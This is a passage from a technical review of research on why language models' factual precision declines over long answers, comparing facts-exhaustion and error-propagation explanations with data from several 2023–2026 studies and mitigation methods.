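GPT-5 was more accurate than the smaller models throughout, but its accuracy fell by 14 to 25 percentage points. It wrote nearly as much about obscure subjects as about popular ones. Its descriptions averaged 30 claims for the most popular rivers and 27 for the least popular. At the precision shown above, that is roughly 22 supported and 8 unsupported claims for a popular river, and 14 of each for an obscure one.

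The size of the gap depends heavily on the evidence given to the verifier. The scores above come from checking claims against the subject's own Wikipedia page. When Braslavski and colleagues added passages from other Wikipedia pages, GPT-5's gap shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters, and from 14 to 8 for cars, mostly because scores for popular subjects fell. Extra evidence can't make a supported claim unsupported, so the verifier, a small Llama model that reads only five paragraphs per claim, must have made mistakes in at least one of the two tests. Still, with either set of evidence, precision fell at each step from the most popular group to the least popular, for all three models in all three fields.

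Two other papers from 2026 report similar results. One of them, *Anchored Decoding*, is mainly about avoiding copyright infringement but also tests Llama 3.1 70B on FActScore's five groups of people. The model's precision was much lower for the two rarest groups, while a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored low on all five.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, compared biographies of FActScore's people with answers about the more popular topics in LongFact, a collection of questions about art, science and other fields. They split each answer into claims, turned the claims into short questions, and put those questions to the same model in a separate session. A score of 1 means that the model never contradicted its long answer:

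| Model family | FActScore people | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.816 | 0.959 |
| Qwen | 0.700 | 0.954 |
| Gemma | 0.697 | 0.919 |
| Mistral | 0.679 | 0.911 |

The score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that repeats the same false date every time gets a perfect score. The two collections also differ in more than the fame of their subjects. Only FActScore consists entirely of biographies, and the people in it range from very obscure to very famous. Fan and colleagues offer fame only as a possible explanation for the difference in scores. Still, more frequent guessing in the biographies would explain the wide gap for the weaker models.

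### Obscure people and obscure facts

So far, rarity has meant the rarity of the subject. Facts can be rare too, even when they concern somebody famous. Harrison Ford and the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru show the difference:

| | Many sources repeat it | Few sources repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison Ford | He is an American actor | The year of a small early role |
| Nisar Ahmad Kakru | He is an Indian judge | The month he became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh |

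Ford's profession probably appears in far more of a model's training documents than Kakru's does, and even some minor facts about Ford may appear more often than the basic facts about Kakru.

Biographies usually begin with nationality and profession and leave minor dates for later, so obscure facts tend to come near the end. A model that knows only widely repeated facts will therefore make more errors in later sentences, even if position itself does not reduce accuracy. The facts-exhaustion explanation, in which a model uses its reliable knowledge first, starts from this overlap between obscurity and late position.

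It also suggests that the decline should depend on how well known the person is. A biography of Ford can run for several paragraphs before it needs a fact that few sources repeat, while one of Kakru needs such facts almost immediately. As noted earlier, GPT-4o gave two different years for when Kakru became chief justice. When a model has no information about a person, its accuracy starts low and can't fall much, so the steepest declines should appear for moderately well-known people. Chakrabarti tested subjects of middling difficulty because accuracy hardly changed with position for the others, which fits this prediction.

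Braslavski and colleagues extracted each river's length from the models' descriptions and compared it with Wikidata, a public database. Because they checked the same type of fact for every river, differences between groups should mainly reflect how well known the rivers are, rather than how rare the type of fact is.

| Average error in river length | Most popular | Middle group | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
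| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5% | 21.5% | 80.2% |

Popular rivers tend to be longer, so the same error in kilometres is a smaller percentage of their length. But errors also grew in kilometres, with GPT-5's root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) rising from 51 km for the most popular rivers to 99 km for the least popular. The percentages are less reliable because Wikidata has errors of its own. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia gave 156, and one discrepancy of that size would add about 20 percentage points to the average for the least popular rivers.

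The evidence on the rarity of facts is less direct. *HalluEntity* (2025) labelled errors in ChatGPT's biographies word by word and found that 36.2% of numbers were wrong, compared with 13.4% of people's names. Exact numbers, such as dates and totals, often appear in few sources. However, the prompt had given ChatGPT the subject's name, which probably explains some of the difference. The error rate also rose within sentences, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. A sentence about a person often begins with the name or a pronoun and ends with the new information, so the riskier content probably comes later here too.

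### How refusals hide the hardest subjects

Most of these scores leave out abstentions, so a model that mainly refuses to write about people it knows little about is scored on easier subjects. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, and each can write about 50 famous people with 90% precision and 50 obscure people with 30% precision. If the first model writes all 100 biographies, it scores 60%, while the second scores 90% if it refuses to write about the obscure people.

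| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people answered | 50 | 50 |
| Obscure people answered | 50 | 10 |
| Average precision | 60% | 80% |

Model B appears far more accurate only because it refused to write about 40 of the obscure people. A refusal may well be better for a reader than an invented biography, but the score doesn't show that Model B can give more correct facts than Model A.

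Real models differ by at least this much. Tu and colleagues got no usable biography from Claude 3 Opus in 42.0% of cases, against 0.4% for Mixtral 8x7B. If Claude had answered every request, its average precision would probably have been lower. The effect on its position curve is harder to predict, because biographies that were wrong from the start would flatten the curve, while those that opened with a few correct facts would steepen it.

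A model's rank on precision can depend on which requests it answers. In tests by Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of 15 models, 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it answered only 72.6% of the requests, while GPT-4o answered 95.5%. On the 5,891 subjects that all five top models answered, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3 Haiku, 95.1% against 93.7%.

Refusals can also hide the effect of rarity, because a model that lacks knowledge may refuse to answer instead of making an error. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia articles and divided the articles into ten levels of difficulty by their importance in a network of links. Llama 3.1 405B refused more often on the hardest level, and the share of its attempted answers that were wrong stayed fairly steady across levels. GPT-4o rarely refused and made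 more errors on the harder questions.

Across all the questions, the results were:

| Share of all questions | Refused | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A precision score alone would not show both differences.

Researchers also remove hard subjects from their tests. Bang and colleagues used only the five easier levels for their long-answer test, because frequent refusals would have made the answers hard to assess. Braslavski and colleagues excluded Wikipedia pages that were very short or that editors had marked as incomplete, which removed more than half of the rivers with an English page. Their least popular group still includes the River Yare and the Renault Avantime. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues dropped names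 for which they found no usable web page. These choices are reasonable, since nobody can check claims without evidence, but they leave the most obscure subjects largely untested. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise argue that current evaluation methods obscure how models behave on rare knowledge.

### What happens inside a model when a name is familiar

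To refuse at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that the subject is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for one using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises the name of, for example, an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about.

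They then changed these patterns to see whether this affected the model's answers. Changing them in one direction made the model refuse questions about subjects it knew, while changing them in the other made it invent details about unknown subjects that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns also interfered with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model produces its next word. The researchers found the patterns in a base model, before its training as a chatbot, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training made use of an existing mechanism.

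A false signal of familiarity could therefore lead a model to write a full biography of someone it has little information about. This might happen if the name appeared often in its training data but the model learned few facts about the person, or if the name resembled a more famous one. The experiments show that forcing this signal on can make a model invent facts, but not how often this happens without intervention or how many of the errors in ordinary biographies the signal causes.

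They also do not show that the model can detect which of its later claims are wrong. The signal reflects how familiar the name is, and Harrison Ford's name should register as familiar whether the next sentence gives his profession or the year of a minor role. The signal could help a model decline to write about an obscure person, but it would not stop the model from guessing little-known facts about a famous one.

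## The view that the model runs out of reliable facts

Long answers may contain more errors because a model has a limited number of reliable facts about a subject and tends to use those first. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion. The model still has a fact after stating it, but a fact is worth stating only once, so each reliable one it uses leaves fewer for later sentences.

The argument has four premises:

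1. A model has learned some facts about a subject better than others.
2. It tends to state the well-learned facts first, or to choose them when it has little room.
3. A demand for length makes it continue after it has stated them.
4. When it continues, it guesses at details instead of repeating itself or keeping to generalities.

Models' accuracy falls sharply on little-known subjects, which is good evidence that they learn some facts better than others. It is harder to establish that they state the best-learned facts first. A model might select facts by some internal measure of certainty, or it might follow the usual order of a biography. These two methods give different results when an obscure fact usually comes early, as a date of birth does in the first sentence of most biographies. In a biography of a little-known judge, a model that selected facts by certainty would leave out the date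 of birth, while one that followed the usual order would guess it.

The length effect requires only that a model choose safer facts when its answer must be short, as GPT-4o seems to do in its 100-word biographies. It does not depend on the order in which the facts appear.

Models also seem to write about the same amount whether or not they know the subject well. GPT-5's descriptions of the least popular rivers were nearly as detailed as its descriptions of other rivers, although only about half of the claims about the least popular ones were supported. A model short of facts could avoid errors by padding, and GPT-4o sometimes does this. Its 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru praises his "expertise and dedication" but also gives the wrong year for his promotion.

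One earlier result fits this view less well. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues fixed the order of the requested facts, small models still did much worse on the fifth fact than on the first. Running out of reliable facts can explain that decline only if the later questions were harder.

### The same length, spread over two topics

To separate exhaustion from length, Zhao and colleagues kept the length of GPT-4o's biographies fixed and varied how much it had to write about each part of a person's life. For the topics "early life" and "career", they used two pairs of prompts:

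- **One topic per answer:** about 400 words on the person's early life, and separately about 400 words on the career.
- **Two topics per answer:** about 200 words on each topic, once with early life first and once with career first.

They combined the claims from the two answers in each pair. Both sets therefore contained about 800 words, half on each topic, and every answer was about 400 words long. The researchers repeated the test with "personal life" as a third topic. They report these scores for two of the three combinations:

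| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% | 2.86 points |
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% | 2.25 points |

The gain for personal life and career was between these two. In both combinations shown, the share of unsupported claims was about 16% lower in answers that covered two topics.

If length itself caused the errors, the two sets should have scored the same. They differed in how much detail GPT-4o had to give on each topic. The two-topic answers also cover the same 200 words' worth of material twice, in a different order, so their combined score counts the easiest facts about each topic twice. The one-topic answers include those facts once and then need another 200 words of detail.

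The accuracy of that further detail can be estimated from the results by assuming that the first 200 words of a one-topic answer are as accurate as a 200-word section, and that both halves of the answer contain the same number of claims. For early life and personal life, the second 200 words would then have a precision of 2 × 82.49 − 85.35, or about 79.6%, compared with 85.4% for the first 200. For early life and career, precision would fall from 88.3% to 83.8%. In both cases, most of the added claims would still be correct.

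Subject matter affected accuracy more than length did. The one-topic answers on early life and career scored 3.5 points higher than those on early life and personal life. Both sets used the same prompt for early life, so if each topic supplied half the claims, the career answers were about seven points more accurate than the personal-life ones. GPT-4o also did better when it could choose facts from any part of a person's life. Its general biographies of about 500 words scored 90.5%, higher than either set of 400-word one-topic answers. Both comparisons support the idea that accuracy depends on how much reliable material the model can draw on.

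Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls in longer answers mainly because the model runs out of reliable facts. They base this partly on finding that later accuracy barely changed when they altered a biography's first sentence or lengthened the text before a fixed section. Their conclusion is based on one 2024 model, GPT-4o, and on differences of two to three points. They could not inspect the model's internal knowledge, so they inferred from its answers that it was running short of facts.

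At least two other explanations fit the result. If an error in a section on someone's career makes further errors about that career more likely, a 400-word section gives errors more room to build up than a 200-word one. The verifier could also be counting true claims as errors, since the more detail a model gives about someone's early life, the more likely it is to mention something true that neither Wikipedia nor a quick web search confirms. The experiment is strong evidence against length itself as the cause, but weaker evidence against these two explanations.

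### What the model thinks of its own claims

If later claims come from less reliable knowledge, a model might be less confident about them even when they are true. Tu and colleagues tested this with the 183 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled:

1. GPT-4 Turbo turned each atomic claim into a question and an answer. "Lanny Flaherty is an American" became "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American".
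2. ChatGPT saw the question and the proposed answer, without the biography, and chose "True" or "False".
3. It then judged the same pair again with a third option, "None of the above".

When given the third option, ChatGPT stopped accepting many true claims that it had accepted before. It did so more often for claims from later in the biographies, and almost never stopped accepting false claims.

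This suggests that ChatGPT was less certain of its later true claims. Because it judged each claim without seeing the biography, earlier mistakes in the text could not have caused this uncertainty. The result therefore favours the view that the model runs out of reliable facts over explanations in which the text already written causes later errors. It does not mean that ChatGPT could detect its errors, since the third option mainly changed its verdicts on true claims.

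The wording of the questions may explain part of the pattern. "None of the above" is an odd reply when asked whether an answer is true, and a model might choose it because it is unsure of the fact or because the question is unclear. Later claims may depend more on earlier text, such as the name of a film mentioned two sentences before, so questions based on them may be less clear outside the biography.

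Tu and colleagues also derive a formula that links these judgements to factual precision. Let *s* be the precision of a passage, *k* the share of its true claims that the model accepts, and *u* the share of its false claims that the model rejects. The model then accepts *sk* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) of all the claims. If it is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average, this share equals *s*, and therefore

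$$s = \frac{1-u}{2-u-k}$$

For ChatGPT, precision estimated this way closely matched the human labels at each position in the biography. In the newer models tested, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, *k* and *u* changed little from start to end. The formula would therefore predict constant precision, so a model whose precision still fell must have become overconfident.

For example, suppose a model always accepts 80% of its true claims and rejects 50% of its false ones. If its precision falls from 80% to 60%, the share of claims it accepts falls from 74% to 68%, so its confidence would fall much less than its accuracy.

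Tu and colleagues suggest that both weaker knowledge and earlier errors contribute to the decline. When they gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages, the models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but the number still rose towards the end. If the passages contained enough material for the whole biography, a shortage of facts would not explain the rise.

### Stopping before the errors begin

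If a model has fewer reliable facts left as an answer goes on, it should be able to improve precision by stopping sooner, being less specific or leaving out doubtful claims. Little of value should be lost if the omitted material is mostly wrong. But any method that removes errors better than chance will raise precision, whatever caused the errors. It is more informative to measure how many correct facts the method loses and whether it helps most where the model knows little.

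Spataru and colleagues tested early stopping in *Know When To Stop*, the 2024 study that introduced the drift score. They reasoned that if correct claims tend to come before incorrect ones, a model can improve its accuracy by ending the text early. Their methods improved accuracy, but the shorter texts gave less information.

The improvement in precision from cutting off the end of a text is weak evidence that the model ran out of reliable facts. Cutting the end will raise precision whenever the errors are concentrated there, including when the model built on an earlier mistake or drifted from the request.

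Stopping early can also discard many correct claims. In Chakrabarti's test on LongFact++, the error rate of Qwen3-32B rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end. If the rate rose linearly and claims were evenly spread through the answer, stopping halfway would improve precision from about 80% to 85% but lose 47% of the correct claims. About three-quarters of the discarded claims would have been true, so position is a poor guide to which claims are wrong, even when accuracy falls steeply.

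### Making doubtful claims less specific

A model with low confidence in a date may still be able to give the right decade. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this partial knowledge in a method called Selective Abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". The model keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, drops the claim if none does, and combines what remains into a new answer.

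To measure what this costs, the researchers estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. If *E* is the set of all people and *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of people for whom a claim would be true, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim that someone was born in London therefore scores about 0.39, and the claim that they were born in England scores about 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim would keep none.

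Goren and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on FActScore's biographies and 76 prompts from LongFact. They plotted the error rate against the information retained, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for LongFact. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

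Two examples from the paper show the cost at different thresholds:

| Answer | Original error rate | With a moderate threshold | With a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b on the film director George Cukor | 69.8% | 38.2%, keeping 68% of the information | 16.7%, keeping 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b on the Marburg virus outbreak of 1967 | 25.9% | 13.7%, keeping 83% | 5.6%, keeping 47% |

The score for the original Cukor biography would fit 13 supported claims out of 43, and the score for the moderate version would fit 21 out of 34. If those are the actual counts, the number of true statements rose as the biography became less detailed, because vague versions of false claims can be true. The strict version, which ends with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult," is much less useful.

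The moderate version still gives Cukor's date of death as 11 August 1993, ten years too late, because the threshold cannot remove an error to which the model assigns high confidence.

The gain over deletion suggests that many wrong details contain some correct knowledge, which fits the premise that models learn facts to different degrees. It is weak evidence about why errors increase over an answer, because making claims more general reduces errors from any source. A general claim is true whenever the specific one is, and is often still true when the specific one is false. It is also easier for a verifier to confirm.

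### Training a model to leave claims out

Calibration-Aware Generation trains a model to separate the facts it considers from the facts it includes. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Only Say What You Know* to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used VeriScore to check each reasoning step and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers to rely only on the reliable steps and add nothing new. A model trained on these examples labels its own reasoning and leaves most of the doubtful material out of its answer.

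Averaged over five collections of prompts, the first stage of training had these effects:

| Model | Factual precision | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% → 64.1% | 75.0% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% → 65.3% | 63.2% → 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

The Qwen models behaved roughly as the exhaustion view predicts, gaining 9 to 11 points of precision and losing 1 to 6 points of recall. A second stage, in which smaller models learned from a larger one, restored Qwen3-8B's recall to 76.8%, with a precision of 69.7%.

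The recall figures understate how much correct information the Qwen models' answers lost. The answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but VeriScore does not count supported claims beyond its target number when it calculates recall. If the target is 20, an answer that falls from 45 supported claims to 20 loses more than half of its correct information, while its recall stays at 100%.

The Llama models improved on both measures. Removing claims cannot increase the number of correct ones, so their training must have done more than teach them when to stop. Luo and colleagues had to train them to reason before answering, so they may have had more room to improve.

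A better test of exhaustion is whether the method helps less when a model has enough facts. Luo and colleagues gave the models external documents and measured VeriScore's combination of precision and recall on biographies:

| Biographies | Gain without documents | Gain with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 → 49.7 | 84.4 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 → 54.7 | 87.6 → 89.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 → 61.1 | 81.3 → 88.3 |

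On the biographies, documents more than doubled Qwen3-8B's original score, so missing knowledge must account for much of its poor performance. Training added less when the model had the documents, although a score near 90 has little room to rise. On FAVA, a collection of information-seeking questions, the gains from training with and without documents were much closer, and Qwen3-8B gained slightly more with them. The biography results support the view that the model runs out of reliable facts better than the FAVA results do.

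The researchers also changed the reliability labels at random during generation. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. This confirms that the trained models use the labels to control answer length. It doesn't show that ordinary models have a similar control, and they often write about as much on subjects they know poorly as on those they know well.

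CURE, a method by Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, asks the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 for each claim. The researchers first train the model to produce claims that somebody could check. They then train it to prefer accurate confidence scores, using pairs of outputs with the same claims but different scores. Finally, they reward it for correct claims according to

$$r = \sum_{k} (z_k - 0.6)$$

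where *z<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if claim *k* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct claim earns 0.4 points and a wrong one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays off on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. Without the 0.6 penalty, the model could keep adding guesses at no cost. When it answers a user, it keeps only the claims to which it gives a confidence of at least 0.8.

On biographies, CURE raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's claims from 45.7% to 65.9%. The paper's headline improvement of 39.9% is a relative gain over another training method, which scored 47.1%. On LongFact, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Liu and Wang report that recall stayed competitive with the original model's, but they measured it on FactRBench, a separate collection with reference lists of facts. It is therefore unclear how many correct facts were lost from the biographies, where accuracy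 rose the most.

The comparison has other weaknesses. CURE supplies its own list of claims, while VeriScore extracts claims from the other models' answers, so the amount of information per claim may differ. VeriScore also scored claims in both CURE's training and the final test, as it did for Calibration-Aware Generation, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write claims that VeriScore marks as supported.

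The confidence scores also remained unreliable. Given a random correct claim and a random incorrect one from the biographies, CURE assigns the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the original model was 69% when the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities of its words. CURE's higher accuracy on biographies therefore can't come from a better ability to tell its right claims from its wrong ones. It may come from a stricter rule about which claims to include, which would reduce errors even if a shortage of facts had not caused them.

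## The view that early errors cause later ones

One explanation for the decline, called error propagation, is that an error already written makes later errors more likely. A language model chooses each new fragment of text by estimating what is likely to follow everything written so far, including its own sentences, and in ordinary use it can't go back and delete a mistake. If a biography wrongly states that a judge studied in Paris, the next sentence might name a Paris college or a professor who taught there. The model would not have added these false details if it had written the right city.

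*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the process in terms of word associations, where a false premise makes a false continuation more likely. Training may also contribute, because a model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but when it answers a question it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

If an earlier error caused a later one, the model should get the later claim right when the earlier error is absent. If the model has instead run out of reliable facts, as the facts-exhaustion view holds, it would get the later claim wrong whatever came before it.

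### A wrong answer and its false defence

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. A model can't reliably work out such answers in a single step, yet both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then had to explain an answer that was often wrong.

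For example, GPT-4 stated that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not.

GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%. But when the researchers showed each model the false claims from its own explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues named this pattern hallucination snowballing. A lack of knowledge can't easily explain errors that a model rejects when shown them on their own, although a model that tends to answer "no" would also do well on a test that contained only false claims.

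Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. Both models got every senator question right, and their error rates were at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But errors could still spread within the reasoning. In one case ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then treated the invented flight as a possible route.

These experiments are good evidence that one error can cause another, but they don't show how often this happens in a biography. The researchers chose questions for which a wrong answer can only be justified with false claims. For example, no true factorisation can show that a prime number isn't prime. A wrong birth year doesn't need to be justified, so the rest of the biography can still be correct. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too, but did not test it.

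### How often one error follows another

If errors spread through an answer, false claims should tend to follow false claims. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in GPT-4o's biographies. They turned each biography into a series of numbers, with 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one, and calculated the correlation between claims *k* places apart:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

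Here *N* is the number of claims in the biography, and each *d* is one claim's number minus the biography's average. A value near 0 means that an error at one place gives almost no information about whether there is an error *k* places later.

The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight places apart. Results for GPT-3.5 were nearly the same. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher correlation of 0.18 between neighbouring claims, but again none beyond the next claim. The researchers concluded that error propagation exists but is weak and short-lived.

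A correlation of 0.1 is a sizeable effect when errors are rare. If each claim is coded as 0 (supported) or 1 (unsupported), the correlation between neighbouring claims roughly equals the error rate after an unsupported claim minus the error rate after a supported one. If 9% of GPT-4o's claims are unsupported, a correlation of 0.1 implies an error rate of about 18% after an unsupported claim, more than double the 8% after a supported one.

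Chakrabarti reports the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference, which makes the effect look much larger. These figures come from Qwen3 models answering the LongFact++ prompts, counting only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims:

| Model | Error rate after a supported claim | Error rate after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
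| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti takes the rising ratio as evidence that errors snowball faster in bigger models. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two error rates stays at about 20 points. The ratio keeps rising because bigger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, so the same difference is divided by a smaller number. The trend also depends on how the models choose their words. In a smaller test where they always chose the most probable token, the ratio peaked at 2.14 for the 4-billion-parameter model and was 1.79 for the 14-billion one.

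A 20-point difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of the correlation between neighbouring errors, at least for small open models.

### Why neighbouring errors may have a common cause

A model may make two errors in a row because both claims concern something it knows little about. Suppose half of a biography covers the person's career, where 10% of the model's claims are wrong, and the other half covers their childhood, where 50% are wrong. Within each half, every claim is right or wrong independently of the others.

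Most errors are in the childhood half, so a claim that follows an error is probably about childhood too. The error rate is therefore 43% after an error and 24% after a correct claim, a ratio of 1.8. This is slightly higher than the largest ratio in the table, even though no error in this example caused another.

Chakrabarti tried to control for topic difficulty by leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong. This reduced the ratio for Qwen3-8B from 2.85 to 1.71, so differences in difficulty explain much of the original figure. The control is incomplete, because it keeps both answers with one error in eight claims and answers with seven, and a single answer can mix easy and hard topics. It may also exclude real cases of propagation, since the worst chains of errors could leave an answer with no correct claims.

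Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own biography, so the correlation they calculated isn't affected by some people being more obscure than others. Difficult topics within a biography could still affect it. But if those topics filled whole paragraphs, claims three or four places apart should also have correlated, and they didn't.

Such a short-range correlation more likely comes from how the fact-checking program divides sentences. If a sentence says that someone joined an orchestra in 1985 but names the wrong orchestra, the program can split it into two claims, one that the person joined that orchestra and one that they joined it in 1985. Both claims are false because of a single mistake.

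Even if propagation caused all of the correlation, dependence on the previous claim alone could not produce a long decline. At Qwen3-8B's rates, a claim that follows a correct one has a 29% chance of being wrong. The chance for the next claim is 29% plus 0.21 × 29%, or about 35%. It then rises to 36% and levels off at 37%. But Chakrabarti's fitted curve for the same model on LongFact++ climbs from 21% at the start of an answer to about 42% at the end. Errors would need to affect much later claims to explain most of that rise.

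### Exercises with one right output

Amit and colleagues report a longer-lasting association in SALT, their collection of exercises that each have exactly one right output. A program can generate that output, so no verifier has to judge whether a claim is true. The exercises include multiplying matrices, predicting what a program will return, and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G).

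The models' accuracy fell over the course of their outputs and was closely associated with their past errors. Outputs with no errors so far usually stayed correct. But when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the chance that the next item was right fell to about 50%. Models with built-in reasoning were more accurate overall, but past mistakes affected them similarly.

Hard exercises can explain part of this association too, since a model that can't do an exercise will make errors throughout. The scoring rule may also add to it. SALT compares each item with the one at the same position in the correct output, so if a model skips one DNA letter, every later letter is out of place and most will count as wrong, even if the model translated each one correctly.

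To test whether the earlier errors themselves mattered, the researchers changed some correct letters in the models' DNA translations to wrong ones, or wrong letters to correct ones, and had the same model write a later letter again. They chose DNA translation because changing one letter doesn't change the right answer for any other letter.

On average, adding errors reduced the chance of a correct letter by 23 percentage points, while repairing errors raised it by 12. In an analysis that included both measures, accuracy over the whole preceding text mattered about twice as much as accuracy over the last ten letters. This is clear evidence that errors can cause later ones at a distance, at least in this exercise.

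Length had a separate effect. With earlier accuracy held constant in the statistical model, the chance of a correct letter fell by 43 percentage points as the output grew, and 95% of that fall came within the first 67 letters. Without this adjustment, the fall was 50 points. Even when every earlier letter was right, the predicted chance of a correct letter fell from 92% to 23% at the longest lengths. These figures suggest that length matters more than Amit and colleagues imply when they describe earlier accuracy as governing later accuracy, with length adding a limited background decline.

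The estimate for length is less certain than the one for errors, because the researchers edited the letters but did not vary the length experimentally. They also caution that their edits were random, while a model's own errors tend to occur in particular places and take particular forms.

### Changing a fact in a biography

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on recalled facts. They took the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography, made it less accurate, and had the model write the rest again. One altered sentence gave Harrison Ford's date of birth as 14 July 1943 instead of 13 July 1942.

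| Factual precision | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

Precision fell by half a point in the second sentence but rose slightly over the rest of the biography as a whole. GPT-4o also wrote slightly less after the altered sentence, averaging 58.6 later claims instead of 60.4. At the measured error rates, that works out to about 5.2 later errors with the altered sentence and 5.6 with the original. The small gain in precision therefore didn't come from writing much less, and there is no sign that the added error caused more errors later.

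However, the alteration was mild. Most claims in the altered sentences were still correct, and a birth date off by a year has few consequences for an actor's later career. A false profession or nationality would have been a harder test, because much of a biography follows from these facts.

Another of their experiments partly fills this gap. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. When the early-life section grew from 100 words to about 400, the precision of the career section fell only from 92.50% to 92.26%. A longer first section should contain more of the model's own errors, so if errors generally made later text less accurate, the career section's precision should have fallen more. The result doesn't rule out errors that spread within one topic.

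Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, started with errors the models had made themselves. They put 200 questions from the SimpleQA collection, mostly about obscure facts, to three chat models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. They continued each answer from two edited versions, one with the right fact in place of the error and one with a different wrong fact. Two people checked the claims that followed without knowing which version they were reading.

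The right fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1% and the average number of later errors from 1.70 to 0.75, while the continuations stayed about the same length. At first sight, this strongly supports error propagation.

But substituting a different wrong fact worked just as well as substituting the right one. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both versions, 45.4% contained a later error after the right fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models also had little correct knowledge for the original error to suppress, since they gave the right fact for only 2 of the 111 items when asked in a separate session.

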